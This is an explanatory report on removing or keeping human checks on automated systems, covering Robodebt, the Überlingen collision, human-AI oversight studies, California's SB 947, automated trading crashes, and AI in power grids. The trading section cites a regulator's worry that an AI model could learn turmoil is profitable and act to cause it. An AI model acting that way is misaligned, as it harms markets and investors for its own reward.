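By Christmas 2016 the department was sending out more than 20,000 debt notifications a week, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. Officers had previously reviewed about that many cases in a year. The comparison is rough, because a notification did not always end in a debt, but it shows why officers could not keep reviewing cases as before at the new volume. If a proper review takes three hours and an officer works 1,600 hours a year, 20,000 reviews a year need about 38 officers, and 20,000 a week need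 nearly 2,000.

Automation also spread errors further, because a faulty rule produces the same error in every file with the same feature, whereas an officer's mistake usually affected one file.

Robodebt raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The department recovered over $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). A government statement, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, counts more than 500,000 victims. The first two sets of figures probably differ because some people never paid, but the statement does not explain its higher count.

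The practice ended because people went to court. In November 2019 the department stopped using averaged income as the only basis for a debt, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. In 2020 the government reduced the averaged debts to zero and settled a class action, which The New Daily puts at $1.2 billion. In a statement, the Prime Minister accused earlier ministers of ignoring warnings from victims, public servants and lawyers for almost five years. The Prime Minister is from the rival party, but the length of time is not in dispute.

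The Royal Commission found Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Mortgage Business. According to the Commission's overview, the department's use of averaging gave inaccurate results and broke the law on how to calculate income. Yet none of the Commission's 57 recommendations would ban automated decisions. It asked for added safeguards: a clear way to have a decision reviewed, plain explanations, published algorithms that outside experts could examine, and a body to audit such systems. One recommendation did call for the agency to remove any feature that lets a marker for vulnerable people expire automatically from their files.

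Before 2015, officers protected recipients because they could look for other evidence and then drop a case. An officer who has to apply averaging cannot protect anyone, so there is some merit in the objection that the unlawful rule caused the harm and that officers applying it by hand would have raised the same debts. Services Australia, which now runs the payments, lists a "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" among the scheme's versions, so staff had not disappeared from every part of it.

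### Two instructions in one cockpit

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. Both carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with the TCAS on other aircraft. If two aircraft get too close, the systems tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. Pilots call such an instruction a resolution advisory.

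In the last minute, a Swiss air traffic controller saw the danger and told the Tupolev to descend. At almost the same moment, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The cockpit timeline in the appendices to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, shows that the Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction. One man said, "It says 'climb'", and another said of the controller, "He is guiding us down." The controller repeated his instruction and told them to hurry. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

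The controller had less information than TCAS at that moment. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that he did not know TCAS had told the Tupolev to climb, because the crew had not told him. He also gave the crew the wrong direction for the other aircraft. The investigators blamed failings in the Swiss control service and unclear procedures for using TCAS.

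Either TCAS or the controller could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed the same instructions. The Tupolev would have climbed away from the descending Boeing if both crews had obeyed TCAS, or descended while the Boeing stayed level if both had listened only to the controller. They collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

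TCAS was an added safeguard, and at Überlingen it contributed to the accident. Without it, the Boeing would have had no reason to descend. This is iatrogenic harm, but it does not count against TCAS in general, which protects crews when nobody contradicts it. The mistake was to add a second authority without deciding which one crews should follow when the two conflicted. The same conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan in January 2001, when a trainee controller contradicted TCAS and two airliners carrying a total of 677 people narrowly missed each other (Albright, 2012). Albright, a pilot, adds that American rules already directed crews to follow TCAS, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, did not address the conflict.

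ICAO later changed its procedures so that pilots follow a resolution advisory even when a controller says otherwise. The BFU had argued that a crew who stopped to consult the controller might run out of time, and that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere comply with it. Universal compliance matters because one crew's safe move depends on what the other crew does. A pilot who follows his own judgement instead of the advisory, even if that judgement is good, makes his aircraft less predictable to the other crew.

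The rule removed very little human control. Controllers still direct traffic until an advisory sounds, and the investigators described TCAS as "a last line of defence" in a passage quoted by FlightGlobal. Pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves and can depart from it to avoid hitting the ground. They lost only the choice to follow a controller instead of the advisory, for less than a minute, in a situation where that choice had killed people.

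### What experiments show about people checking AI

Most discussion of human oversight assumes that a person and an AI together will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this assumption by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

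People and AI together did better than people alone, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual results spread), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

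In one study, an AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Those who are bad at it may accept its errors, which is automation bias, or reject its correct answers. The usual remedies, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output, made no significant difference.

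A little algebra shows why checking a good system is hard. Suppose that software proposes actions, and that a share p of its proposals are right. A reviewer refuses a share c of the wrong proposals and a share f of the right ones. She reduces the number of errors only if

c(1 − p) > f · p, which means c/f > p/(1 − p)

If all errors matter equally and 73% of an AI system's proposals are right, a reviewer must be at least 2.7 times as likely to refuse a wrong proposal as a right one to avoid doing more harm than good. When 99% are right, she must be at least 99 times as likely. As AI systems improve, a reviewer whose skill stays the same will therefore start to do more harm than good.

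They rarely do. Let H be the harm from carrying out a wrong proposal and L the harm from refusing a right one. The condition becomes

c/f > p/(1 − p) × L/H

If H is 20 times L, the reviewer of the 99% system needs a ratio of only about 5. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy can therefore still make a system safer, if refusing does little harm and the errors she catches are the most harmful ones. The meta-analysis could not detect this because it compared average performance on measures researchers had chosen, such as accuracy. Its results also varied widely between experiments, came mostly from artificial tasks and predate the current generation of AI. They are a good reason not to assume that a human check helps, but only weak evidence for removing one where a single error could be disastrous.

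In 2022 Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, made the more political objection that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can legitimise bad systems. People often can't do the checking the rules require, but a reviewer's presence reassures the public and gives the agency someone to blame when something goes wrong. Green proposed that before agencies adopt a system, they show that it is fit for use and that people can oversee it. Robodebt supports part of his case, because its central rule was wrong for everyone with Mia's pattern of work. Officers would have used their time better by rejecting the rule once than by correcting its results one by one.

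### When taking people out is fragilizing

A human check's ability to protect people depends on whether the reviewers have a manageable number of decisions, enough time, an independent source of information and the power to refuse. Removing reviewers who have all four makes a system more fragile.

Independent information matters most, because without it the reviewer can only repeat the software's reasoning. The welfare officers could ask an employer when someone had worked, and Petrov could check the satellite warning against ground radar. But independence is not enough if the other source is worse than the software. The Tupolev's crew also had a second source, the controller, who knew less than TCAS about what both aircraft were about to do.

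When two aircraft are a minute apart, there is no time for a discussion, but a government can delay collecting a welfare debt for months at little cost. Where a decision can be delayed like this, an organisation that leaves its reviewers no time has created the shortage itself and can end it without giving up the software.

Volume is harder to fix because an organisation that automates its decisions usually wants to make more of them. Each increase leaves less attention for each case and exposes more people to any faulty rule. The organisation can choose to make fewer decisions, although the choice is often presented as one between hiring an impossible number of reviewers and having none. The department could have kept using software to find discrepancies and sent only as many letters as its officers could check. That would have brought in less money, but much of the extra money was never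 owed.

A reviewer must have real power to refuse, which means she can stop a decision without risking her job. This power is the only one of the four that can do harm on its own. The Tupolev's crew had full power to disregard TCAS, but too little time and information to use it well. When there is no way to provide enough time and information, as in the last minute before a collision, people are safer without the power. For decisions that can wait, an organisation that cannot provide them should first ask whether the software needs to make the decision at all.

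### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Such systems include AI and simpler statistical tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation. An employer who relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

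The law is strongest on the power to refuse. If a reviewer doubts an output, it can't legally be used, and employers may not punish employees for helping to enforce the law. That protection might cover a reviewer who refuses too many dismissals, but the wording doesn't mention reviewers, so a court would have to decide.

Before passing the bill, the legislature weakened its requirement for what information the reviewer must gather. The June draft required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for legislators. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), lets the reviewer use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews. It allows but does not require her to consult an independent source.

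In an example from the committee's analysis, a company put AI cameras in its delivery vans, and the system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer would see the other car in the footage, but if she reads only the log of safety violations, she will find that it matches the driver's low score, and on a plain reading of the law she has corroborated the decision. The driver knows what happened, but the law does not require anyone to ask him. The employer must tell him about the system's role when announcing the decision, and he can then request a description of his data. The June draft would have given him a copy of the data itself.

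SB 947 does not limit how many cases a reviewer handles or set a minimum time for each. The fine is $500 per violation, which a large employer could treat as a running cost, although courts can also award punitive damages. Another weakness is that the law does not define "primarily relies", as the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out. An employer could claim that the system was only one factor and skip the review, but must prove that claim once someone has shown that a system played a part in the decision.

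Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the June draft, arguing that it would burden small firms, invite lawsuits and discourage tools that might reduce bias. The final version protects employees but no longer covers independent contractors, so it does not apply when an app cuts off a self-employed driver's account. Software may already manage these contractors' work with little human contact.

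The ban on relying solely on software removes a practice, but an employer can comply by adding a person who approves every dismissal after a few seconds. Dismissals suit a stricter review because most can wait a few days, and a wrongful one harms the employee far more than the delay harms the employer. Employers could require the reviewer to consult at least one source that the system did not use and to hear from the employee before the decision. They could also include cases with known errors in her work and record what share of those she refuses, and what share of sound cases she refuses by mistake. Those two rates are the c and f of the calculation above, and they would show whether her review reduces harm.

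## Automated trading: what regulators removed and what they added

Stock exchanges gave up human review of individual trades long before employers used software to dismiss people. Around 2000, traders still made most US share trades by hand, on an exchange floor or by telephone. By 2010 the fastest exchanges could accept an order, execute it and reply in less than a thousandth of a second, according to *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* (Schapiro, 2010). Mary Schapiro then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of US share markets.

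Automated trading is too fast for people to approve each trade. After a crash in 2010, the SEC and the exchanges ended some practices and put automatic controls on others. A broker's huge loss in 2012 and a turbulent morning in 2015 then tested both kinds of remedy. The programs that set off the 2010 crash and the 2012 loss followed simple fixed rules and predate modern AI.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

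On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated jointly, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the summary of their report. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

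Investors were worried about European government debt that day. By 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it completed the order in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had traded partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

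The program sold more as trading volume rose, but high volume often doesn't mean high demand. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. In a 14-second period after 2:45, they traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, which was about 49% of the roughly 55,000 traded in total. A program selling 9% of that total would offer about 5,000 more contracts, although these firms had added only about 200 to their holdings.

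By then the standing offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price steadied and then rose. The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 during the recovery. The market could evidently absorb an order of that size when enough buyers were present, though the fast selling had probably helped drive them away. Five years later, US prosecutors also accused Navinder Sarao, a British trader, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud in 2016.

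The fall had by then reached ordinary shares. Some firms profit from small price gaps between markets, so they bought cheap E-Minis and sold shares against them. This usually keeps prices consistent, but it also ties the two markets closely together. As share prices dropped, automatic pauses halted trading at many market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell. Their staff had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many firms withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but couldn't keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume.

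Each firm had good reason to pause, but because so many paused at once, some sell orders could be filled only at stub quotes. These are placeholder prices, such as one cent to buy or $100,000 to sell, at which nobody expects to trade. An investor who sold 100 shares of a $40 company at one cent would have received $1 instead of $4,000. That evening, the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The extreme harm fell on a small part of the market, since over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

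### The remedies of 2010

Stub quotes were a side effect of an earlier protective rule. Exchanges required market makers to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times, so that investors would always find someone to trade with. When it banned stub quotes, the SEC (2010) explained that a market maker who didn't want to trade could nominally comply by posting one.

The SEC approved a stricter version of the duty instead of dropping it. From 6 December 2010, market makers had to keep their quotes within 8% to 30% of the best price on the market, depending on the circumstances, according to *SEC approves new rule blocking market maker ‘stub quotes’* (Langton, 2010). If the best offer for the $40 share is still $40, even the widest band rules out quotes below $28. The band moves with the best price, so it doesn't prevent a steady fall. The SEC received no comments on the proposal, which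 suggests that few people stood to lose from it.

Regulators also ended "unfiltered" access, which let customers of some brokers send orders to an exchange without the broker checking them first. A rule adopted in November 2010 required brokers to block orders that looked erroneous or exceeded preset financial limits. But this protection depended on every broker building a filter that worked.

The main safeguard the exchanges added was a trading halt for single shares. From June 2010 they stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five, at first only for companies in the S&P 500. Limit up-limit down later replaced this system. It sets a moving band around a share's recent price, blocks trades outside the band, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge.

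The exchanges also agreed in advance which erroneous trades they would cancel. On 6 May they had chosen the 60% threshold only after the event. A firm that bought a falling share and sold something else to hedge it therefore risked having only one of the two trades cancelled, which gave it another reason to stay out of the market.

### Knight Capital and the code nobody deleted

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US trading in listed shares, lost over $460 million because of a program it had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how this happened.

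The old program, Power Peg, filled a customer's order by sending a series of smaller ones to the exchanges. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped the program once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, the program, if run, would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

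In July 2012 Knight prepared a program to replace Power Peg and handle a new type of trading on the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a yes-or-no setting on each order. A technician then missed one of the eight servers when copying the new program to them, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of the failure.

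Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, the firm's system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but they did not generally read messages of that kind. After the opening, senior staff watched the unwanted holdings grow in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and no automatic control stopped the orders when the account exceeded the limit.

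Knight's staff uninstalled the new program from the seven working servers while they searched for the fault. Engineers often undo the latest change after a failure because they know the system ran safely without it. But the old software on those servers still included Power Peg, and it had been safe only while no orders used the flag. Staff restored it without stopping the new orders that carried the flag, so more orders set off Power Peg.

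Knight could have deleted Power Peg in 2003 with almost no disruption, since nobody used it, and the flag would then have had nothing to start. But deletions need to be checked. Knight meant to delete the program in 2012, but the deletion failed on one of eight servers, which led to the loss. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the update could have prevented it. Power Peg would also have stayed idle on that server if Knight had given the new program its own flag.

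The rule against unfiltered access had been in force for about a year. Knight had controls earlier in its system but too few at the point where orders left for the exchanges, and its compliance staff had concluded that it met the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC 2013). The penalty may have made other brokers more careful, but Knight's much larger loss had already given them a reason to be.

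FindKnowDo's *Chairman Schapiro Statement on Knight Capital Group Trading Issue* reports that Schapiro credited the new halts and cancellation rules with limiting the effect on the market. The protection was partial, since there were still 37 stocks in which the price moved by over 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

### 24 August 2015

Three years later, one morning's trading put the single-share halts to a much larger test. In *US Equity Market Structure*, written for BlackRock, Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) called it the first true opportunity to assess the reforms that followed 2010. BlackRock had an interest in how regulators responded because it runs exchange-traded funds, which suffered most that morning.

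An exchange-traded fund trades like a share, but its value comes from the assets it holds, such as shares. If the fund becomes cheaper than its holdings, traders normally buy it and sell the holdings, which closes the gap. On 24 August they often couldn't do this. The New York Stock Exchange used a partly manual process to open trading on volatile days, and by 9:35 a.m., five minutes after the official opening, it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. Those companies' shares were already trading on other exchanges, but at less reliable prices than usual. In the opening minutes, the quantity of exchange-traded products on offer near the current price was over 90% lower than normal. These figures come from an SEC staff study that Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces in part.

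Plunging fund prices set off 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. An executive at the exchange operator Bats put the count at 1,529 in Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan ‘Clearly Erroneous’ Revamp* (2016). More than 80% of the 1,278 involved exchange-traded products, an SEC official said in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*. Some securities stopped trading several times, so 1,278 is more likely the number of halts, although the official described it as the number of securities.

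The halts then slowed the recovery. NYSE Arca, the main listing exchange for many of the funds, limited how far a price could move when trading resumed. SEC staff found that these limits restricted rebounds and may have caused further halts, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. For example, if a fund whose holdings are worth $95 has fallen to $70, each pause lasts five minutes, and each reopening can raise the price by at most 10%, the fund can reach $77 after the first pause, about $85 after the second and about $93 after the third. Even if everyone can see that the price is wrong, it takes 15 minutes to get close to $95, and anyone who sells in the meantime gets too little. This harm is iatrogenic, because the limits were meant to protect investors from bad prices.

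A separate safeguard halts the entire US market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. It did not take effect. The largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8%, but the official index fell only 5.2%, because the New York exchange was slow to open some stocks and the index used the previous day's closing price for every stock that hadn't yet opened there.

### Repairing the halts

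The exchanges and the SEC kept the halts and changed how they end. Previously, other exchanges could resume trading in a share after ten minutes even if its main exchange had not reopened it. Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) made them wait for the main exchange unless that exchange had a technical failure, and prohibited trading from resuming without price bands. The exchanges expected this to reduce repeat halts. NYSE Arca proposed wider limits on reopening prices. An earlier amendment had changed the reference price for shares that did not trade at the opening, to avoid halts that did not reflect unusual volatility.

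An SEC advisory committee had instead recommended ending the pauses but keeping the bands, so that a share stuck at the edge could keep trading within them. In my example, buyers could then have raised the fund's price as fast as the bands allowed, without waiting for trading to reopen after each pause.

The New York Stock Exchange stopped accepting stop-loss orders, one of the changes in its *Strengthening U.S. equity*. These orders are instructions to sell once a price falls to a chosen level, and they added to the selling in 2010 because each fall triggered more of them. Brokers can still offer the same service from their own computers, so the exchange may have moved some of this selling elsewhere without ending it.

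The halts remained a trial for years. Federal Register (2017) records an extension to April 2018, and the SEC made them permanent only in 2019. The long trial let regulators correct mistakes, but investors bore the cost of finding them.

### Which remedies held

The ban on stub quotes has the fewest ways to fail because an exchange can reject a one-cent quote automatically, without knowing whether the market is in trouble or why. The ban's own effect is hard to measure by comparison with 2010, since the limit up-limit down rule also blocks trades at such prices.

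The effect of ending unfiltered access is harder to assess because nobody can count the faulty orders that brokers' filters have stopped, whereas Knight's failure was widely reported. That case shows that a broker can believe it complies and still lack a working control where one is needed, but one case cannot establish how often filters fail.

The evidence on halts is mixed. The five-second stop in 2010 coincided with the turning point in the E-Mini, and it applied to everyone trading that contract. In 2015 the exchanges halted individual funds while many of the shares they held kept trading or had not yet opened. A pause gives buyers time to return, but they also need reliable prices. Two days are too few to establish a rule, especially since such a short stop may have helped in 2010 only because the fall had no lasting cause.

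Regulators also left alone the first practice in the chain, so investors may still use programs that sell a fixed share of trading volume regardless of price. A ban would have been hard to write because many harmless orders are also tied to volume, and a fund company could have evaded it by setting a minimum price too low to matter.

### What slower trading would cost

A regulator could have gone much further and slowed all trading. Schapiro said that many large investors, including pension funds, told the SEC in 2010 that automation and competition had reduced their costs. Brokers' commissions had never been lower, and spreads, the gaps between buying and selling prices, had narrowed.

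Suppose slower trading widened the average spread by one cent, so that the investor in each trade paid half a cent more per share. If investors traded 5 billion shares a day, 250 days a year, they would pay an extra $6.25 billion a year, more than 13 times Knight's loss. The spread and volume figures are invented, and part of the cost would be extra income for market makers. Even so, slowing the whole market could easily cost more than the failures it prevented.

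Slower markets can also crash. Schapiro noted that the fall of October 1987 was steeper and lasted longer than that of May 2010, although trading relied less on technology in 1987. In 2015, slow manual openings in New York made matters worse for the funds, because traders in the faster parts of the market had to guess the prices of stocks that had not yet opened.

This is a strong argument against removing automation from trading but a weak one against narrower removals, because investors' savings did not depend on one-cent quotes or on Knight keeping a program it no longer used.

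### Similar models, similar trades

Regulators now worry that AI could make many trading firms act alike at the same moment, a risk familiar from the 2010 crash. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and react similarly under stress. It also raised the possibility of a model learning that turmoil is profitable and acting to cause it.

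Suppose each of ten market makers withdraws on one turbulent day in ten. All ten will be absent together on about one such day in 10 billion if their reasons are unrelated, but on one in ten if they all use the same model. Buying models from different suppliers would help less than this suggests. In 2010, firms with separately built systems paused together because they were all watching the same prices fall.

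It is unclear how far AI already controls trading. A 2024 survey by two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of financial firms used AI, but only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey covered everything from fraud detection to customer service, so its figures are a poor measure of AI's role in trading. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, reported that these authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI.

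The official proposals mostly add safeguards. The Bank of England's committee planned closer monitoring, and in October 2024 the International Monetary Fund advised authorities to adapt trading halts for crashes that AI might cause. The events of 2015 are a reason to test both the halts and the restart of trading across linked markets together.

A narrower removal would bar AI programs from sending orders without a meaningful price limit. Exchanges could enforce this without understanding the model, and a program could no longer sell into an empty market at any price. Sellers who urgently need to get out would be worse off, since their orders might go unfilled when prices are falling fastest. The rule would have done little for Knight, whose losses came mainly from the quantity it traded, so programs would also need a firm limit on their total position.

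## AI in power grids and industrial control systems

Unlike an exchange, which can halt trading for five minutes, a power grid cannot pause, because generators have to produce as much electricity as customers are using at every moment. A large mismatch can black out a region within seconds.

Control systems keep electricity supply and demand in balance. Sensors measure voltage, current and temperature. A local controller, usually a small rugged computer, compares the readings with limits set by engineers and operates breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect lines. A supervisory system brings readings from many sites to a control room, where operators can also send commands to the breakers. Chemical plants use similar systems to control valves, pumps and heaters. If a reactor gets too hot, a controller lets in more cooling water, and a separate safety system shuts the reactor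 down if the cooling fails. Engineers call all this equipment operational technology.

### From forecasts to direct control

Forecasting is the most loosely coupled use of AI in a grid. A model predicts tomorrow's demand from the weather and past use, and planners decide which power stations to run. If the forecast is wrong, they usually have hours to buy more power, and they keep some generators in reserve for such errors.

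Maintenance decisions leave even more time. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with other US agencies and partners in six countries, describes an invented company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The agencies would let the software read the plant's data but not change anything. The main risk they name is that staff replace equipment too early. A missed failure would be worse, especially if staff had stopped doing their own inspections.

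When AI advises operators, they may have only minutes to judge its recommendation. A model might recommend moving power from an overloaded line to another, and the operator has to accept or refuse before the line overheats. With direct control, the software moves the power itself. Some newer controllers already run small models that balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. CISA warns that when AI acts on equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice, and that tighter coupling of actions raises the risk of cascading failure.

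The connection between a model and the equipment matters more here than the type of model. A demand forecast becomes direct control once a company lets it start and stop generators automatically, even if the model itself is unchanged. The company can undo this by cutting the connection and keeping the forecast.

### Perrow's case for giving up some technologies

Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators thought it had closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but that meant only that the system had signaled it to close. A reading from another instrument made them think there was too much water, so they reduced the emergency flow, and part of the core melted.

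In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called a system complex if small failures in separate parts can combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators cannot understand in time. Tight coupling lets the combined failure spread too fast to stop. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

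Perrow thought added safeguards could not fix this, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs, and one more part adds 100. The parts in most pairs never affect each other, but designers have to know which ones can. Perrow also doubted that one organisation could handle both tight coupling, which requires staff to follow central orders immediately, and complexity, which requires those nearest the equipment to investigate and improvise.

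Perrow weighed each technology's potential for catastrophe against what societies would lose without it. He concluded that they should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict genetic engineering and marine transport, and keep but improve chemical plants and airliners. He classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly simple, because their failures spread quickly but along paths that engineers can mostly foresee.

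AI could make grids more complex in Perrow's sense. An engineer can check a conventional relay's setting to find out why it disconnected a line, but may not be able to find out why a model moved power from one line to another. CISA accepts much of Perrow's premise. It says that adding AI usually makes the whole system more complex, and that adding it to an existing control network "inevitably generates new failure states". But CISA recommends managing those failures, whereas by Perrow's reasoning, a company would first have to show that it needs the AI.

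### The reply from high-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. They looked at US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the power company Pacific Gas and Electric. On the carriers, officers gave orders through the ranks in routine work, but when flying became busy, decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Perrow had thought this combination impossible. Crews trained constantly, several people checked the same things, and commanders rewarded those who reported their own mistakes.

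These findings show that good organisation can prevent many accidents, but not that it can prevent all of them. The researchers chose organisations with good records, and a few decades are too short to rule out rare disasters. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many close calls and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better. But Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because its supporters can attribute any long period without an accident to luck.

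Aircraft carriers were safe because they had many skilled people who understood the equipment and could stop it. Their record therefore supports using AI in a grid only if the power company keeps such people. A company that installs AI in order to employ fewer of them cannot use that record to defend its decision.

### The attack on Ukraine's grid

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian power company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open breakers. Attackers struck two other companies within about half an hour. They opened breakers at more than 50 substations, where companies switch lines and change voltages, and about 225,000 customers lost power. The attack did not involve modern AI. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) traces the likely preparations to May 2014, when the attackers were sending emails with infected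 attachments.

The attackers mostly used the control systems as designed. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert based on interviews with staff, reports that they operated the breakers through remote-access software. The companies believed the attackers had stolen genuine login details. The US team could not itself examine the technical evidence, but other reports supported the account. The US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers in CISA's 2021 update to the alert.

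The attackers also tried to delay the recovery. They corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers from the control room. They erased computers, arranged for backup power supplies to switch off, and blocked one company's call centre for three hours with a flood of calls.

The companies took their supervisory systems offline and sent engineers to operate the substations by hand. The sources agree that manual switching ended the outage within hours, but their figures differ. Idaho National Laboratory says power was restored in six hours, while its earlier training document, *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020), gives less than four. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) gives three hours for 30 substations belonging to one company.

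More than two months later, the companies were still running the substations by hand. Replacing equipment and learning to trust it again both take time. Michael Assante, a grid security specialist, told E&E News that attackers could remain hidden elsewhere in a company's systems after the attack seemed to be over.

In December 2016 attackers cut off 200 megawatts of demand at a single Ukrainian substation. Crews again switched to manual operation, and the outage lasted an hour and a quarter. Investigators later found malware that could identify control devices on a network and send them commands without a person directing it.

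Manual switching shortened both outages but prevented neither, and it depends on having enough crews. In Baltavia, the training document's invented country, staff cuts have left enough line workers for only a few substations at a time, and each visit takes at least three hours. At three hours a visit, 25 crews could restore 50 substations in six hours, but five crews would need 30. Some hospitals' generators might be short of fuel by then, so an outage five times as long could do more than five times the harm.

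### A law to study removal

Ukraine's recovery persuaded some American politicians that older technology could be safer. Senators Angus King of Maine and Jim Risch of Idaho proposed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act. King's *King, Risch Reintroduce Legislation to Protect Energy Grid from Cyber-Attacks* (2017) describes a "retro" approach of replacing key computer-connected devices with analogue and human-operated ones, so that an attacker would have to touch the equipment. According to the Sun Journal, King said the idea came from Idaho National Laboratory researchers who had studied the Ukraine attack.

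Congress passed the act in December 2019 as section 5726 of a defence law. The text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, set up a two-year pilot programme in which energy companies could volunteer to test "analog and nondigital control systems" and other ways of isolating their most critical systems. It authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group to evaluate the results and write a national strategy. It did not require any company to remove anything or give federal agencies power to issue new rules.

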